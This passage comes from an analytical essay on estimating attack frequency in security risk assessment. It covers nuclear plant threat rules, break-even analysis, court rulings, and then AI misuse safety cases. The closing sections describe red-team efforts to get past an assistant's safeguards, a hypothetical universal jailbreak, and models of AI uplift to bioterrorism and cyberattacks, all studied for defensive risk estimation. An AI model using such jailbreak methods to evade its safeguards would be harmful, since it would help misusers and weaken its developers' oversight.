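The rule has a second limit, which has little to do with likelihood. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) says the 2003 orders described the threat as the largest reasonable one that a regulated private guard force should be expected to defend against under existing law. The 2007 rule kept this idea. Private guards may not own anti-aircraft missiles, so the NRC left attacks from the air out of the threat. About 820 of the 919 public comments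 had asked it to consider barriers such as shields of steel beams and cables around reactors, but the NRC refused. It denied that it was discounting the danger and said that the armed forces and aviation authorities were responsible for stopping aircraft, while plants had to be ready to limit the damage.

A regulator that gives an attack zero weight therefore doesn't always believe the attack is improbable. It may have made someone else responsible for stopping the attack, or may think that no owner could stop it. This weakens the objection as a description of what regulators believe. However, the regulator's reason doesn't help a plant if the agency responsible for stopping the attack fails.

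Commenters also accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of choosing which threat to assume based on cost. A federal court had ruled in 1987 that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, and the NRC insisted that it had not done so. But it acknowledged that the relative costs of different methods might affect its guidance on how to comply. That guidance is confidential and contains the detailed description of the attackers' weapons.

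GAO had recommended explicit criteria for what private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat. The NRC argued in the 2007 notice that detailed criteria would restrict its judgement too much, but GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented, citing the 2007 rule.

Without such criteria, the boundary can depend on a single vote. In January 2009 NRC staff proposed adding capabilities to the secret part of the threat. The proposal failed on a two-to-two vote, with one seat vacant, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. A fifth commissioner's vote could have changed the weight of those capabilities from zero to one without any change in what terrorists could do.

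### Reducing the threat to fit the defences

Kirkham and Kuperman argue that the United States "artificially" reduces the assumed threat to a level that owners can afford or the law allows them to meet. They point to the weapons and the bomb size that the NRC cut after the industry objected. They also think the NRC treats aircraft inconsistently, since it requires designers of new reactors to plan for a crash but leaves crashes out of the assumed threat.

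The history of 2003 supports much of this. The commissioners removed weapons that their own threat specialists considered plausible, and at least one commissioner wanted to know first whether guards could cope with them. It is harder to say how much the removals were due to cost and how much to the legal limits on private guards. Kirkham and Kuperman blame pressure from the industry, but GAO, which reviewed the commissioners' voting records, described the removals as policy judgements about what was reasonable.

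If a regulator leaves attacks out of the design basis threat because they are hard to defend against, the missing attacks are the ones most likely to succeed. A plant may then have a P_E of 0.95 against every attack in the design basis threat but do badly against those left out. This biases the P_E used in a risk calculation. Leaving out attacks only because they are improbable would not cause this bias.

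Kirkham and Kuperman would still assume an attack, but it would be the same one for every American nuclear facility, public or private, where an attack could be catastrophic. Owners would defend against as much of it as they could, and the government would have to find the money or troops to handle the rest. This would separate the question of what attackers might do from the question of who should pay to stop them, but someone would still have to judge which attacks are credible.

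They also report the criticism that a design basis threat gives too much attention to the most severe attack. Early reactor engineers made a similar mistake when they designed for the worst credible accident and neglected smaller but more frequent ones. Probabilistic risk assessment later corrected this for accidents, but security has had no such correction. The two criticisms are compatible, because a regulator can leave out some plausible severe attacks and still give those it includes more weight than their frequency deserves.

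### The aircraft rule

In June 2009 the NRC began to require designers of new reactors to assume that a large commercial aircraft hits the plant. They had to show that the core would stay cooled or the containment around it would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would stay cooled or its storage pool would hold. They did not have to estimate how often such crashes occur.

The NRC kept this requirement outside the design basis threat and described it as an extra margin of safety. So engineers can be required to plan for an attack that guards do not have to stop. Existing reactors did not have to meet the new standard, although the NRC had ordered all plants in 2002 to prepare for large fires and explosions.

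Kirkham and Kuperman object that if a crash is credible enough to matter for a new reactor, it should matter for an old one. An attack may well be equally likely at both, but strengthening a wall on a drawing is much cheaper than rebuilding one around a working reactor, so a regulator could reasonably impose the requirement only on new designs. That argument depends on cost, which the NRC is allowed to consider when it requires an extra margin of safety but not when it decides what adequate protection requires.

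The requirement may soon end. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to attach end dates to many of their regulations. The NRC withheld the end date for the aircraft rule in January 2026 after critical public comments, but adopted one that April. The rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it. The NRC must first ask the public about the rule's costs and benefits, and can then extend it for up to five years.

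Jeremy Groom, the NRC official who also defended the changes to mock attacks, gives the reasons in Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026). He says the agency always saw the rule as an enhancement, not a necessity. He thinks the benefit no longer outweighs the cumulative cost now that so many companies are proposing new reactors. He adds that better airport and aircraft security has changed the extreme scenarios the rule was meant for.

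The point about airport security is a claim about likelihood, and the point about cost depends on one. Suppose strengthening a reactor building costs $1 million per year of the plant's life and would prevent $5 billion of damage in a crash. Someone who says this is not worth the money is assuming that deliberate crashes happen less than once in 5,000 years at each plant. Building more reactors would not by itself change the answer, because the number of plants protected rises along with the total cost. Having many different designs might change it, if each design needs its own analysis and companies build only a few reactors of each.

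The NRC could therefore introduce the assumed crash without estimating its frequency, but Groom's argument for dropping it relies on a belief about that frequency, which he does not state as a number.

### What counts as a credible risk

The NRC proposed security rules in June 2026 that were still not final in late October. They come from another of the president's orders, signed in May 2025, in which he told the agency to make its reactor security rules "responsive to credible risks". "Credible" could mean that an attack is likely enough to worry about, that attackers are capable of it, or that it would do serious harm.

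The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) repeats the phrase in its discussion of physical security but does not define it. The provisions themselves rely mainly on attackers' capabilities and the consequences of an attack. They keep the design basis threat, which describes what attackers can do. The new "achievable" target sets depend on what those attackers could destroy and how much radiation would reach people nearby. Operators could stop defending spent fuel stores outside an operating reactor's protected area against the design basis threat, because an attack there would release less radiation.

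The NRC also considers feasibility, as it did in 2007. It would remove disease-causing agents from the list of items that guards must keep out, because a plant can't reasonably be expected to identify them. It does not suggest that attackers have become less likely to use them.

The NRC does not justify these changes with an attack frequency, but it estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and the handling of secret information, would save the industry and the agency a net $45 million to $52 million a year. If a successful attack cost $10 billion, one additional successful attack about every 200 years across all American plants would cancel those savings. The NRC maintains that security would remain adequate, so it does not expect an increase. But "credible" has no definition, so a future commission could use the word to remove an attack from the threat on grounds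 of likelihood, capability or harm.

### When a yes-or-no judgement is enough

Defenders of the design basis threat can accept that choosing it involves likelihood and still deny that they need a frequency. To sort attacks into credible and not credible, a regulator only has to know on which side of a boundary each one falls. Suppose that the boundary is one attack in 100,000 years and that experts give these ranges (all invented):

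| Attack | Plausible frequency | Include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small armed group | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000 years | Yes |
| Assault that needs a state's special forces | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 million years | No |
| Very large truck bomb | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10 million years | Unclear |

The experts' estimates for the special forces attack differ by a factor of 100, but all of the experts would leave that attack out. Their disagreement matters only for the truck bomb, because their estimates for it fall on both sides of the boundary. The real dispute in 2003 was also about a case near the boundary, and the staff changed their judgement after the industry commented.

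The reply is strongest for attacks that differ only in size. Guards who can defeat six attackers can normally defeat five with the same weapons, so the regulator needs to choose only a maximum size, without estimating how likely each smaller group is. The reply is weaker for attacks of different kinds, because a plant whose guards can defeat any number of gunmen may still be helpless against an aircraft. The regulator therefore has to judge each new kind separately.

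People can be confident in even a rough judgement of likelihood and still be wrong. Before September 2001, according to Kirkham and Kuperman, the NRC kept the assumed number of attackers low partly because intelligence agencies thought they would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. That conclusion didn't require a yearly frequency, and the attack by 19 hijackers that month disproved it. The NRC now reviews the threat twice a year with help from those agencies, but the major revisions after 1993 and 2001 both came only after an attack had shown that the old limits on the assumed attack were wrong. AI developers, by contrast, have no official description of the misusers they should plan for.

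An error in choosing the threat matters less if the defences weaken gradually beyond the boundary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects guards who face a stronger force than they prepared for to keep resisting, with a "graded reduction in effectiveness". By 2006 it had approved voluntary mock attacks that went beyond the design basis threat, for plants that had clearly won their first two exercises. Such tests could show how much a plant's safety depends on the choice of threat. If a sixth attacker lowers a plant's P_E from 0.9 to 0.8, a mistake about group size is tolerable, but if P_E falls to 0.3, the plant's safety depends on the regulator having guessed the number correctly.

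## Which decisions can be made without an attack frequency

Once a regulator has chosen which attack to assume, people still have to decide which defences to buy, where to put them and when to stop. Some of these decisions come out the same whatever the attack frequency is. To see which, write s for the attackers' chance of success, 1 − P_E. The earlier risk formula becomes:

R = P_A × s × C

### Choosing between two measures at one site

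Suppose that a plant's owner is choosing between a stronger door, which would lower the attackers' chance of success by Δs₁, and better cameras, which would lower it by Δs₂. The expected loss that each would prevent in a year is:

- Door: P_A × Δs₁ × C
- Cameras: P_A × Δs₂ × C

Dividing one reduction in loss by the other cancels P_A and C and leaves Δs₁ ÷ Δs₂. If the door lowers an attack's chance of success by 0.15 and the cameras lower it by 0.05, the door prevents three times as much loss, however often attacks occur. If the two cost the same, the door is the better purchase.

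The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers in the United States, compared body scanners with routine pat-downs in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011), declassified in 2024. The analysis assumed that somebody tries to carry a bomb on their body through a checkpoint. Over 13 years, screening with scanners would cost about $11.2 billion even if the technology never improved, and screening with pat-downs would cost about $17.2 billion. Scanners would also reduce the bomber's chance of success more than pat-downs would. Because scanners were both cheaper and more effective, they were the better choice at any attack frequency.

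The calculation needs P_A when the better measure costs more. Suppose that the door costs $4 million a year and the cameras $1 million, and that a successful attack would cost $10 billion. The cameras prevent more loss per dollar at any attack frequency, but an owner who could afford either may still want the door's extra protection. The door lowers the chance of success by 0.1 more than the cameras do, which saves an average of $1 billion more per attempt. That justifies the extra $3 million a year only if attempts exceed 3 in 1,000 years. The cameras are worth buying only if attempts exceed 2 in 1,000 years, and below that rate the owner should buy neither.

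The cancellation also assumes that neither measure changes P_A. At a site where attackers now have a 0.3 chance of success, a floodlit fence might lower that chance to 0.25 and a hidden sensor might lower it to 0.2, so the sensor appears to provide twice the benefit. But the fence might also deter half of all attackers, while the hidden sensor would deter no one. For every attack that would have occurred without either measure, there would then be 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 successful attacks with the fence and 0.2 with the sensor. The original attack frequency still cancels, but the owner now has to estimate what share of attackers each measure would deter.

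### Comparing sites and kinds of attack

Attacks of different kinds, or at different sites, have their own frequencies, f₁ and f₂. The ratio of their yearly risks is:

R₁ ÷ R₂ = (f₁ ÷ f₂) × (s₁C₁ ÷ s₂C₂)

An analyst who assumes that both attacks occur knows only the ratio of their conditional risks. In the earlier example, an armed assault had ten times the conditional risk of turbine sabotage but only half the yearly risk, because employees attempted sabotage twenty times as often.

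To rank the two, the analyst needs only the ratio of their frequencies. Here the analyst would need to know only whether employees attempt sabotage more than ten times as often as armed groups attack. The analyst might be able to tell from incidents at other industrial sites, even if those incidents reveal little about how often anyone attacks a reactor.

Adding likelihood to the other terms instead of multiplying causes a different error. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart criticise a scale that the Department of Homeland Security often used to decide which targets to protect. By their account, the department gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of one. A target that scored 80 for vulnerability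 and consequences but that nobody would attack would rank above one that scored 55 and that somebody was certain to attack, since the second would total only 75. Multiplying would give the first target a risk of zero.

Even a correct ranking does not show whether any of the risks is worth spending money on. Mueller and Stewart point out that New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but also more likely to suffer a tsunami. City officials would want to know how likely a tsunami is before paying for defences against one.

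### Deciding whether a measure is worth its cost

A measure that costs k dollars a year pays for itself if P_A × Δs × C is greater than k. The attack frequency at which the two are equal is the break-even frequency:

Break-even frequency = k ÷ (Δs × C)

Suppose a measure costs $5 million a year and lowers the attackers' chance of success by 0.2, and a successful attack would cost $100 billion. Each attempt would cost $20 billion less on average. Dividing $5 million by $20 billion gives 0.00025, so the measure pays for itself if there are more than 2.5 attempts per 10,000 years. The manager only has to judge whether P_A is above or below 0.00025, without estimating P_A itself.

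The break-even frequency is only as good as the other numbers in it:

| Reduction in the chance of success | Loss from a successful attack | Break-even frequency per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $100 billion | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | $100 billion | 10 |
| 0.2 | $10 billion | 25 |
| 0.05 | $10 billion | 100 |

The record of attacks on operating reactors gave an upper bound of 1.5 assaults in 10,000 reactor-years, or 7.5 if only the last ten years are counted. In the last three rows, the break-even frequency is above both bounds, so the measure is not worth its cost under either. In the first row, it falls between them, so an analyst would reject the measure based on the whole record but could not rule it out based on the last ten years alone.

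### How the method works in practice

The White House's Office of Management and Budget recommends break-even analysis to agencies that cannot put a number on the benefits of a rule. TSA added such an analysis to *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), its final rule on body scanners, after public comments on its 2013 proposal. The scanners cost about $205 million a year. To cover that cost, they would have to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. Multiplying the annual cost by those intervals gives the direct loss TSA assumed per attack, roughly $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion. TSA left out indirect losses, such as a fall in air travel. Including them would make the scanners easier to justify.

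These figures count attacks that the scanners prevent, not attempts. If scanners lowered a bomber's chance of success by 0.5, they would prevent one attack for every two attempts on average, so someone would have to try every 2.6 to 12 years.

Mueller and Stewart applied the method to a much larger sum. They estimate that American governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism about a decade after September 2001 than before it. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, assume that this extra money halves the risk. They then ask how many successful attacks a year there would have to be, in the absence of all counterterrorism measures, for the spending to break even:

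| Size of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| Attacks of September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |

The first row, for example, is $75 billion ÷ (0.5 × $500 million). They compare these numbers with the record of the twelve years after September 2001, when 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States came to light, and those terrorists killed 19 people. They conclude that the increase was probably too large. Counting undisclosed plots would not change their conclusion, because they doubt that the authorities would have kept quiet about their biggest successes.

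The same method gives a less clear answer for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that spending lowered the risk by 90 percent, it would pay for itself by preventing one attack on the scale of September 2001 every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart accept that some people would find that rate plausible, while others would regard the 2001 attacks as an aberration. The analysis doesn't settle whether the FBI prevents attacks that often, but it shows that this is the point in dispute.

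Insurance prices offer one outside check on a threshold. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a property worth $303 million was $9,541. Mueller and Stewart calculate that insurers therefore expected an attack on such a property less than once in 30,000 years. The calculation assumes that an attack would destroy the whole property. If the damage were only partial, the same premium would imply more frequent attacks. The federal government also shares the insurers' losses, which probably keeps premiums low. The estimate is still useful because insurers lose money if they set it too low.

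### When the main benefit is deterrence

A break-even calculation can go badly wrong if a measure works mainly by discouraging attempts. Suppose that a measure lowers the attackers' chance of success from s to s′, and that a fraction r of them still attack. The expected loss it prevents in a year is:

P_A × (s − r × s′) × C

Another measure costs $5 million a year and protects against the same $100 billion loss. It lowers the chance that an attack succeeds only from 0.4 to 0.38, but it deters nine attackers in ten. A manager who ignored deterrence would calculate a reduction of 0.02 and a break-even frequency of 25 attacks in 10,000 years. When deterrence is included, the reduction is 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.38, or 0.362, and the break-even frequency falls to about 1.4 in 10,000 years. The manager's threshold would be eighteen times too high, which might lead them to reject a very good measure.

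TSA considered it reasonable to assume that scanners deter attackers, but did not estimate how much. It quoted RAND Corporation researchers Andrew Morral and Brian Jackson, who argue that a radiation detector at a port could be worth its price even if it never finds anything. That is true, but the detector would also find nothing if nobody ever planned to get past it. Without evidence of how many attackers changed their plans, the argument could justify almost any visible security measure.

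Mueller and Stewart's thresholds account for deterrence because they include it in their 50 percent risk reduction, but that figure is also an assumption. They doubt that deterrence contributes much, because a determined terrorist can easily find another target. They also note that there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new security was in place. The first argument is about threat shifting. The second is stronger evidence against the idea that many terrorists were waiting for an opportunity.

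Deterrence also makes a break-even calculation hard to check afterwards, because P_A in the formula is the frequency of attempts without the measure.

### Deciding whether the total risk is tolerable

To judge whether a plant is safe enough, a regulator compares its total yearly risk with a limit. For accidents, the NRC uses an objective of no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. In the earlier worked example, the attackers had a 0.28 chance of destroying a target set. If that always damaged the core, attacks would meet the same objective only if:

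P_A × 0.28 ≤ 1 in 10,000, so P_A ≤ 3.6 in 10,000 per year

The risk of core damage from attacks would equal the objective if attacks came about once in 2,800 years. With the same plant defences, the risk would be 28 times the objective if attacks came once a century, and less than a three-hundredth of it if they came once in a million years.

Attacks also should not use up the whole objective. The NRC's 1986 safety goals excluded sabotage, but if one limit covered both accidents and attacks, and accidents already accounted for half of it, attacks could occur at most 1.8 times in 10,000 years. The upper bound from the full record, 1.5 per 10,000 years, would just meet this limit, but the bound of 7.5 from the last ten years would not. Every other kind of attack that could damage the core would also need a share of the allowance.

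Sandia's difficulty-scoring method cannot combine the risks into a single number either, as Wyss, Hinton and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Risk-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis for Security Assessment Problems*.

Much of the NRC's approach to accidents depends on such a total. *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers 1999), a paper from the agency's executive director to its commissioners, describes three regions of risk. In the first, owners must provide adequate protection whatever it costs. In the second, the NRC considers further improvements if the benefits justify the cost. In the third, where risk is below the safety goals, the NRC would not be justified in asking for more. The NRC would need an attack frequency to place the risk from attacks in one of these regions, and to weigh the cost of improvements in the second. But the paper also records that the commissioners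 saw no need for a general definition of adequate protection, which helps explain how the NRC can call a plant's security adequate without an attack frequency.

Sometimes an upper bound on the frequency is enough. If everyone agrees that groups attempt assaults on a plant less than once in 1,000 years, a P_E of 0.9 keeps core damage from assaults below once in 10,000 years. If people can agree only that assaults come less than once in ten years, P_E has to be 0.999 to meet the same limit, and no realistic number of mock attacks could confirm that. The frequency is irrelevant only if an attack could do no serious harm, as may be true of some new reactor designs.

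### Must a regulator study an attack whose likelihood it cannot estimate?

American courts have considered whether the lack of an attack frequency excuses a regulator from studying attacks. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 makes federal agencies examine the significant environmental effects of their major decisions, but does not tell them what to decide. In December 2002 the NRC ruled in four licensing cases that this law did not require it to examine terrorism. *NRC Denies Licensing Contentions on the Risk of Sabotage* (Gunter, 2003) is an account by one of the groups that lost, which had raised 14 concerns about two plants in North and South Carolina, including a hijacked airliner and the sabotage of dams that the cooling systems relied on. The commissioners replied that there was "no meaningful way" to estimate the probability of an attack on a specific facility.

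The NRC gave the same answer about Diablo Canyon, a plant in California whose owner wanted to store spent fuel there in 140 casks of steel and concrete. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, went to court with the Sierra Club and a county resident. They won in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) rejected all four of the NRC's reasons:

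| The NRC's reason | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| An attack is too far removed from the decision to license the store. | The NRC was reviewing its whole security programme because of this threat. |
| Nobody can determine the risk, so a study would be meaningless. | The NRC can study weapons, weak points and releases without a probability. |
| The law does not require a worst-case analysis. | The challengers asked for the range of likely effects, not the worst. |
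| A public review is the wrong place for sensitive information. | The NRC can withhold such information and still carry out the study. |

The judges responded to the second reason by writing that dismissing the risk as "unquantifiable" "misses the point". The NRC had required plants to prepare for an assumed attack since 1977. In 1983 it had also proposed that where data were scarce, as with sabotage, experts could describe the risk in words instead of numbers. The court also doubted that the risk was impossible to quantify, and cited the government's national terrorism alert system. This was its weakest point, since a national alert level is little help in estimating how often anyone will attack one fuel store.

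Likelihood still mattered under the ruling. The law required a "hard look" only if the risk was "not insignificant", and the Ninth Circuit inferred from the NRC's own security work that the risk was significant. But an agency might guard against an attack it considers extremely unlikely because the harm would be so great. The court asked for an analysis of s and C, and a rough judgement that P_A was not negligible.

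The plant's owner appealed to the Supreme Court. In a brief in that appeal, *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, the Department of Justice asked whether the NRC must consider an attack even if it cannot quantify the risk well enough to help its decision. The Court declined to take the case. The NRC then wrote a supplemental environmental assessment for Diablo Canyon. The challengers called it inadequate and asked to see secret security information in a closed hearing, but the Ninth Circuit denied their petition in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011).

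Elsewhere the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept to its old position. In 2007, during its review of a 20-year licence extension for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, it refused to examine an aircraft attack. The state sued, and the NRC argued that the attack, not the licence, would be the legal cause of any damage. On 31 March 2009 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, agreed with the NRC. Ten days later, Bauser (2009), in *Recent Court of Appeals Decision in New Jersey Dep't. of Environmental Protection*, sent the ruling to the NRC's licensing judges on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, which was objecting to a study of terrorist attacks on the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain.

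One of the two independent grounds for the Third Circuit ruling that Bauser enclosed is that the law covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's decision. An aircraft attack would require a crime by somebody else and a failure by the agencies that protect the airspace, over which the NRC has no authority. The Ninth Circuit had held that this test did not apply, and had asked only whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative". The Third Circuit disagreed, and added that building a new fuel store might in any case have a closer connection to an attack than renewing an old licence. It also held that taking security precautions against a danger does not by itself create a duty to study that danger under this law.

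The other ground is that the NRC had already studied sabotage and concluded in 1996 that the resulting core damage and releases would be no worse than those from a severe accident. New Jersey had offered no evidence to the contrary and no better way to analyse an attack.

The two courts disagreed much more about causation than about quantifying risk. The Third Circuit accepted that an agency cannot avoid a study merely by saying it cannot quantify a risk, but it expected the challengers to show that a more useful analysis was possible. The court's second ground relies on assuming an attack, because comparing the releases from sabotage and accidents does not require P_A. But in its 1996 study, the NRC also called the risk from sabotage "small" while conceding that it could not accurately quantify the threat. Calling the risk small is a claim about yearly risk, which the comparison of releases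 cannot support without some belief about how often sabotage occurs.

Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the rulings left the two regions with different law. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied its 2006 decision to something other than a nuclear plant, the redevelopment of a four-block Navy site in San Diego, and found that the government had met its obligations.

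## How current AI misuse assessments treat the number of attempts

Researchers who estimate the harm from AI misuse usually estimate the number of people who will attempt it. AI companies usually choose their safeguards without such an estimate, although some of their risk judgements depend on attackers being rare.

### A safety case that includes attack frequency

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a formula much like the one for nuclear plants. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer argues that its safeguards keep the added harm below a threshold, such as a certain number of expected deaths a year. It cannot use the argument in the template by Goemans and colleagues, that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm.

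The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need to ask. A red team, people paid to act as attackers, then tries to get useful answers. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. Real attackers would also lose time whenever the developer banned their accounts. Banning red team members would disrupt the exercise, so the developer instead estimates that delay and adds it to their times.

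These effort curves show how much the safeguards slow attackers down, but not how much harm they prevent. To estimate the harm prevented, Clymer and colleagues use a time-cost curve, p(t), which gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. Experts estimate one curve for a world without the assistant and another for an assistant without safeguards. The developer then shifts the second curve to account for the time attackers spend evading safeguards. If safeguards turn one month's work into four, the chance of success after four months is the same as it would be after one month without them.

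Some attackers give up sooner than others, so the experts also estimate f(t), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. The yearly risk is then:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and the integral is the average chance of success. These are the same three terms as in P_A × (1 − P_E) × C.

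Suppose that attackers spend one, four or twelve months on an attempt, with these chances of success (all invented):

| Time spent | Share of attackers | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 4 months | 40% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 9% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.4% | 3% | 1% |

The uplift from the safeguarded assistant is the difference between 1 percent and 0.4 percent, multiplied by a, the number of attempts a year, and D, the damage per success. If each success causes $10 billion of damage, the uplift is $600 million a year with ten attempts and $6 billion with 100. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, the same red-team results would justify releasing the assistant with ten attempts a year but not with 100.

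One of the paper's equations appears to contain a misprint. Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for the world without the assistant, but their formula for the risk in that world uses the curve for the assistant without safeguards. A developer who followed the formula literally would subtract 3 percent from 1 percent in the example and conclude that releasing the assistant makes the world safer. Any safeguards that slowed attackers down would give the same absurd result.

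### Who counts as an attacker, and how many there are

In this safety case, an attempt means that a novice, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the route in question. The number of attempts therefore excludes experts, well-funded groups and anyone who gives up within two weeks. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds within two weeks. They acknowledge that their method suits harms that take weeks of work, and they leave quicker ones as an open problem.

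They also assume the same number of attempts per year whether or not the assistant is available. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. Choosing a conservative number of attempts is harder than it sounds, because an AI system may attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

Suppose the assistant in the example doubles the number of attempts from 10 to 20 a year. Expected successes rise from 10 × 0.4 percent to 20 × 1 percent, which adds $1.6 billion of damage a year. A cautious developer who assumes 20 attempts both with and without the assistant will calculate only $1.2 billion, because the calculation subtracts the harm from ten attempts that would not have happened without the assistant.

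The developer relies on expert judgement to estimate the number of attempts. A red team can keep testing the safeguards while the assistant is in use, but this doesn't measure how many people will misuse it. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more useful than no model.

The same assumption affects their plan for emergencies. They simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any request as if it had no safeguards. In their example, the yearly risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer who can respond within one month has time to spare. But they assume that the jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts. If news of it attracted more attackers, the developer would have less time.

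### Lone attackers and epidemics

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the numbers that Clymer and colleagues leave to experts, for one narrow danger. The report, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, considers an individual or very small group that makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Its model has six parameters:

- the number of people of a given type
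- the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the effect of the authorities and other obstacles in stopping them
- the share who would try in a given year
- the probability that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti applies the model to about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. In the main scenario, Righetti assumes that AI enables another 10 percent of the science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, that it helps produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory, and that nobody adds further safeguards.

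Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

| | Baseline | With the AI in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
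| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

If AI also helped people identify new viruses that could cause epidemics, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

Righetti estimates that, among people able to make the virus, about 0.3 per million biologists would try each year, compared with 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million others. The last two figures double in the AI scenario, so Righetti, unlike Clymer and colleagues, allows for AI making people more willing to try. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than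 biologists.

Righetti based the estimates on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other kinds of event, a forecasting survey and interviews. The reviewers gave similar figures, but they were responding to Righetti's report, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

The increase is easier to defend than either total. Some of the most uncertain parameters, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic, are the same with and without AI. Errors in them therefore largely cancel when Righetti compares the two, but not when someone compares the result with a fixed limit. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, which would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' central estimates imply 6,000 additional deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death, which would not meet that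 definition.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Cyberattacks happen every day, so their frequency should be easier to estimate than that of epidemics started by terrorists. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to do this for nine scenarios, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that spy on one another. In each scenario, the yearly harm is the product of four factors:

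Number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, then asked how each would change if attackers had full access to an AI system that could solve particular hacking test problems. Linking the factors to test problems lets anyone update the risk estimate when a better system appears.

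Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The nine gave estimates with ranges, discussed their differences in a workshop and then estimated again. Their estimates of quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm per attack) varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. Only the disagreement about quantities grew as the test problems became harder.

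Experts' predictions may vary more for the number of attackers than for the success rate partly because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. If attackers now succeed 40 percent of the time, experts can predict at most a 2.5-fold increase, but they can predict 100 times as many attackers. Murray and colleagues mention this explanation as a possibility. Even so, a wide spread in any factor makes the total just as uncertain, whatever causes the spread.

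The finding gives some support to assuming an attack, since this would remove the numbers of attackers and attempts from the calculation. But the harm per attack would remain, and the experts disagreed about that too. Across the nine scenarios, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with an AI model that played five imaginary experts. In an earlier comparison on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would raise the total risk were also much higher, in some cases over ten times the model's. The model may therefore have underestimated the increase in the other scenarios.

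The results suggest that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

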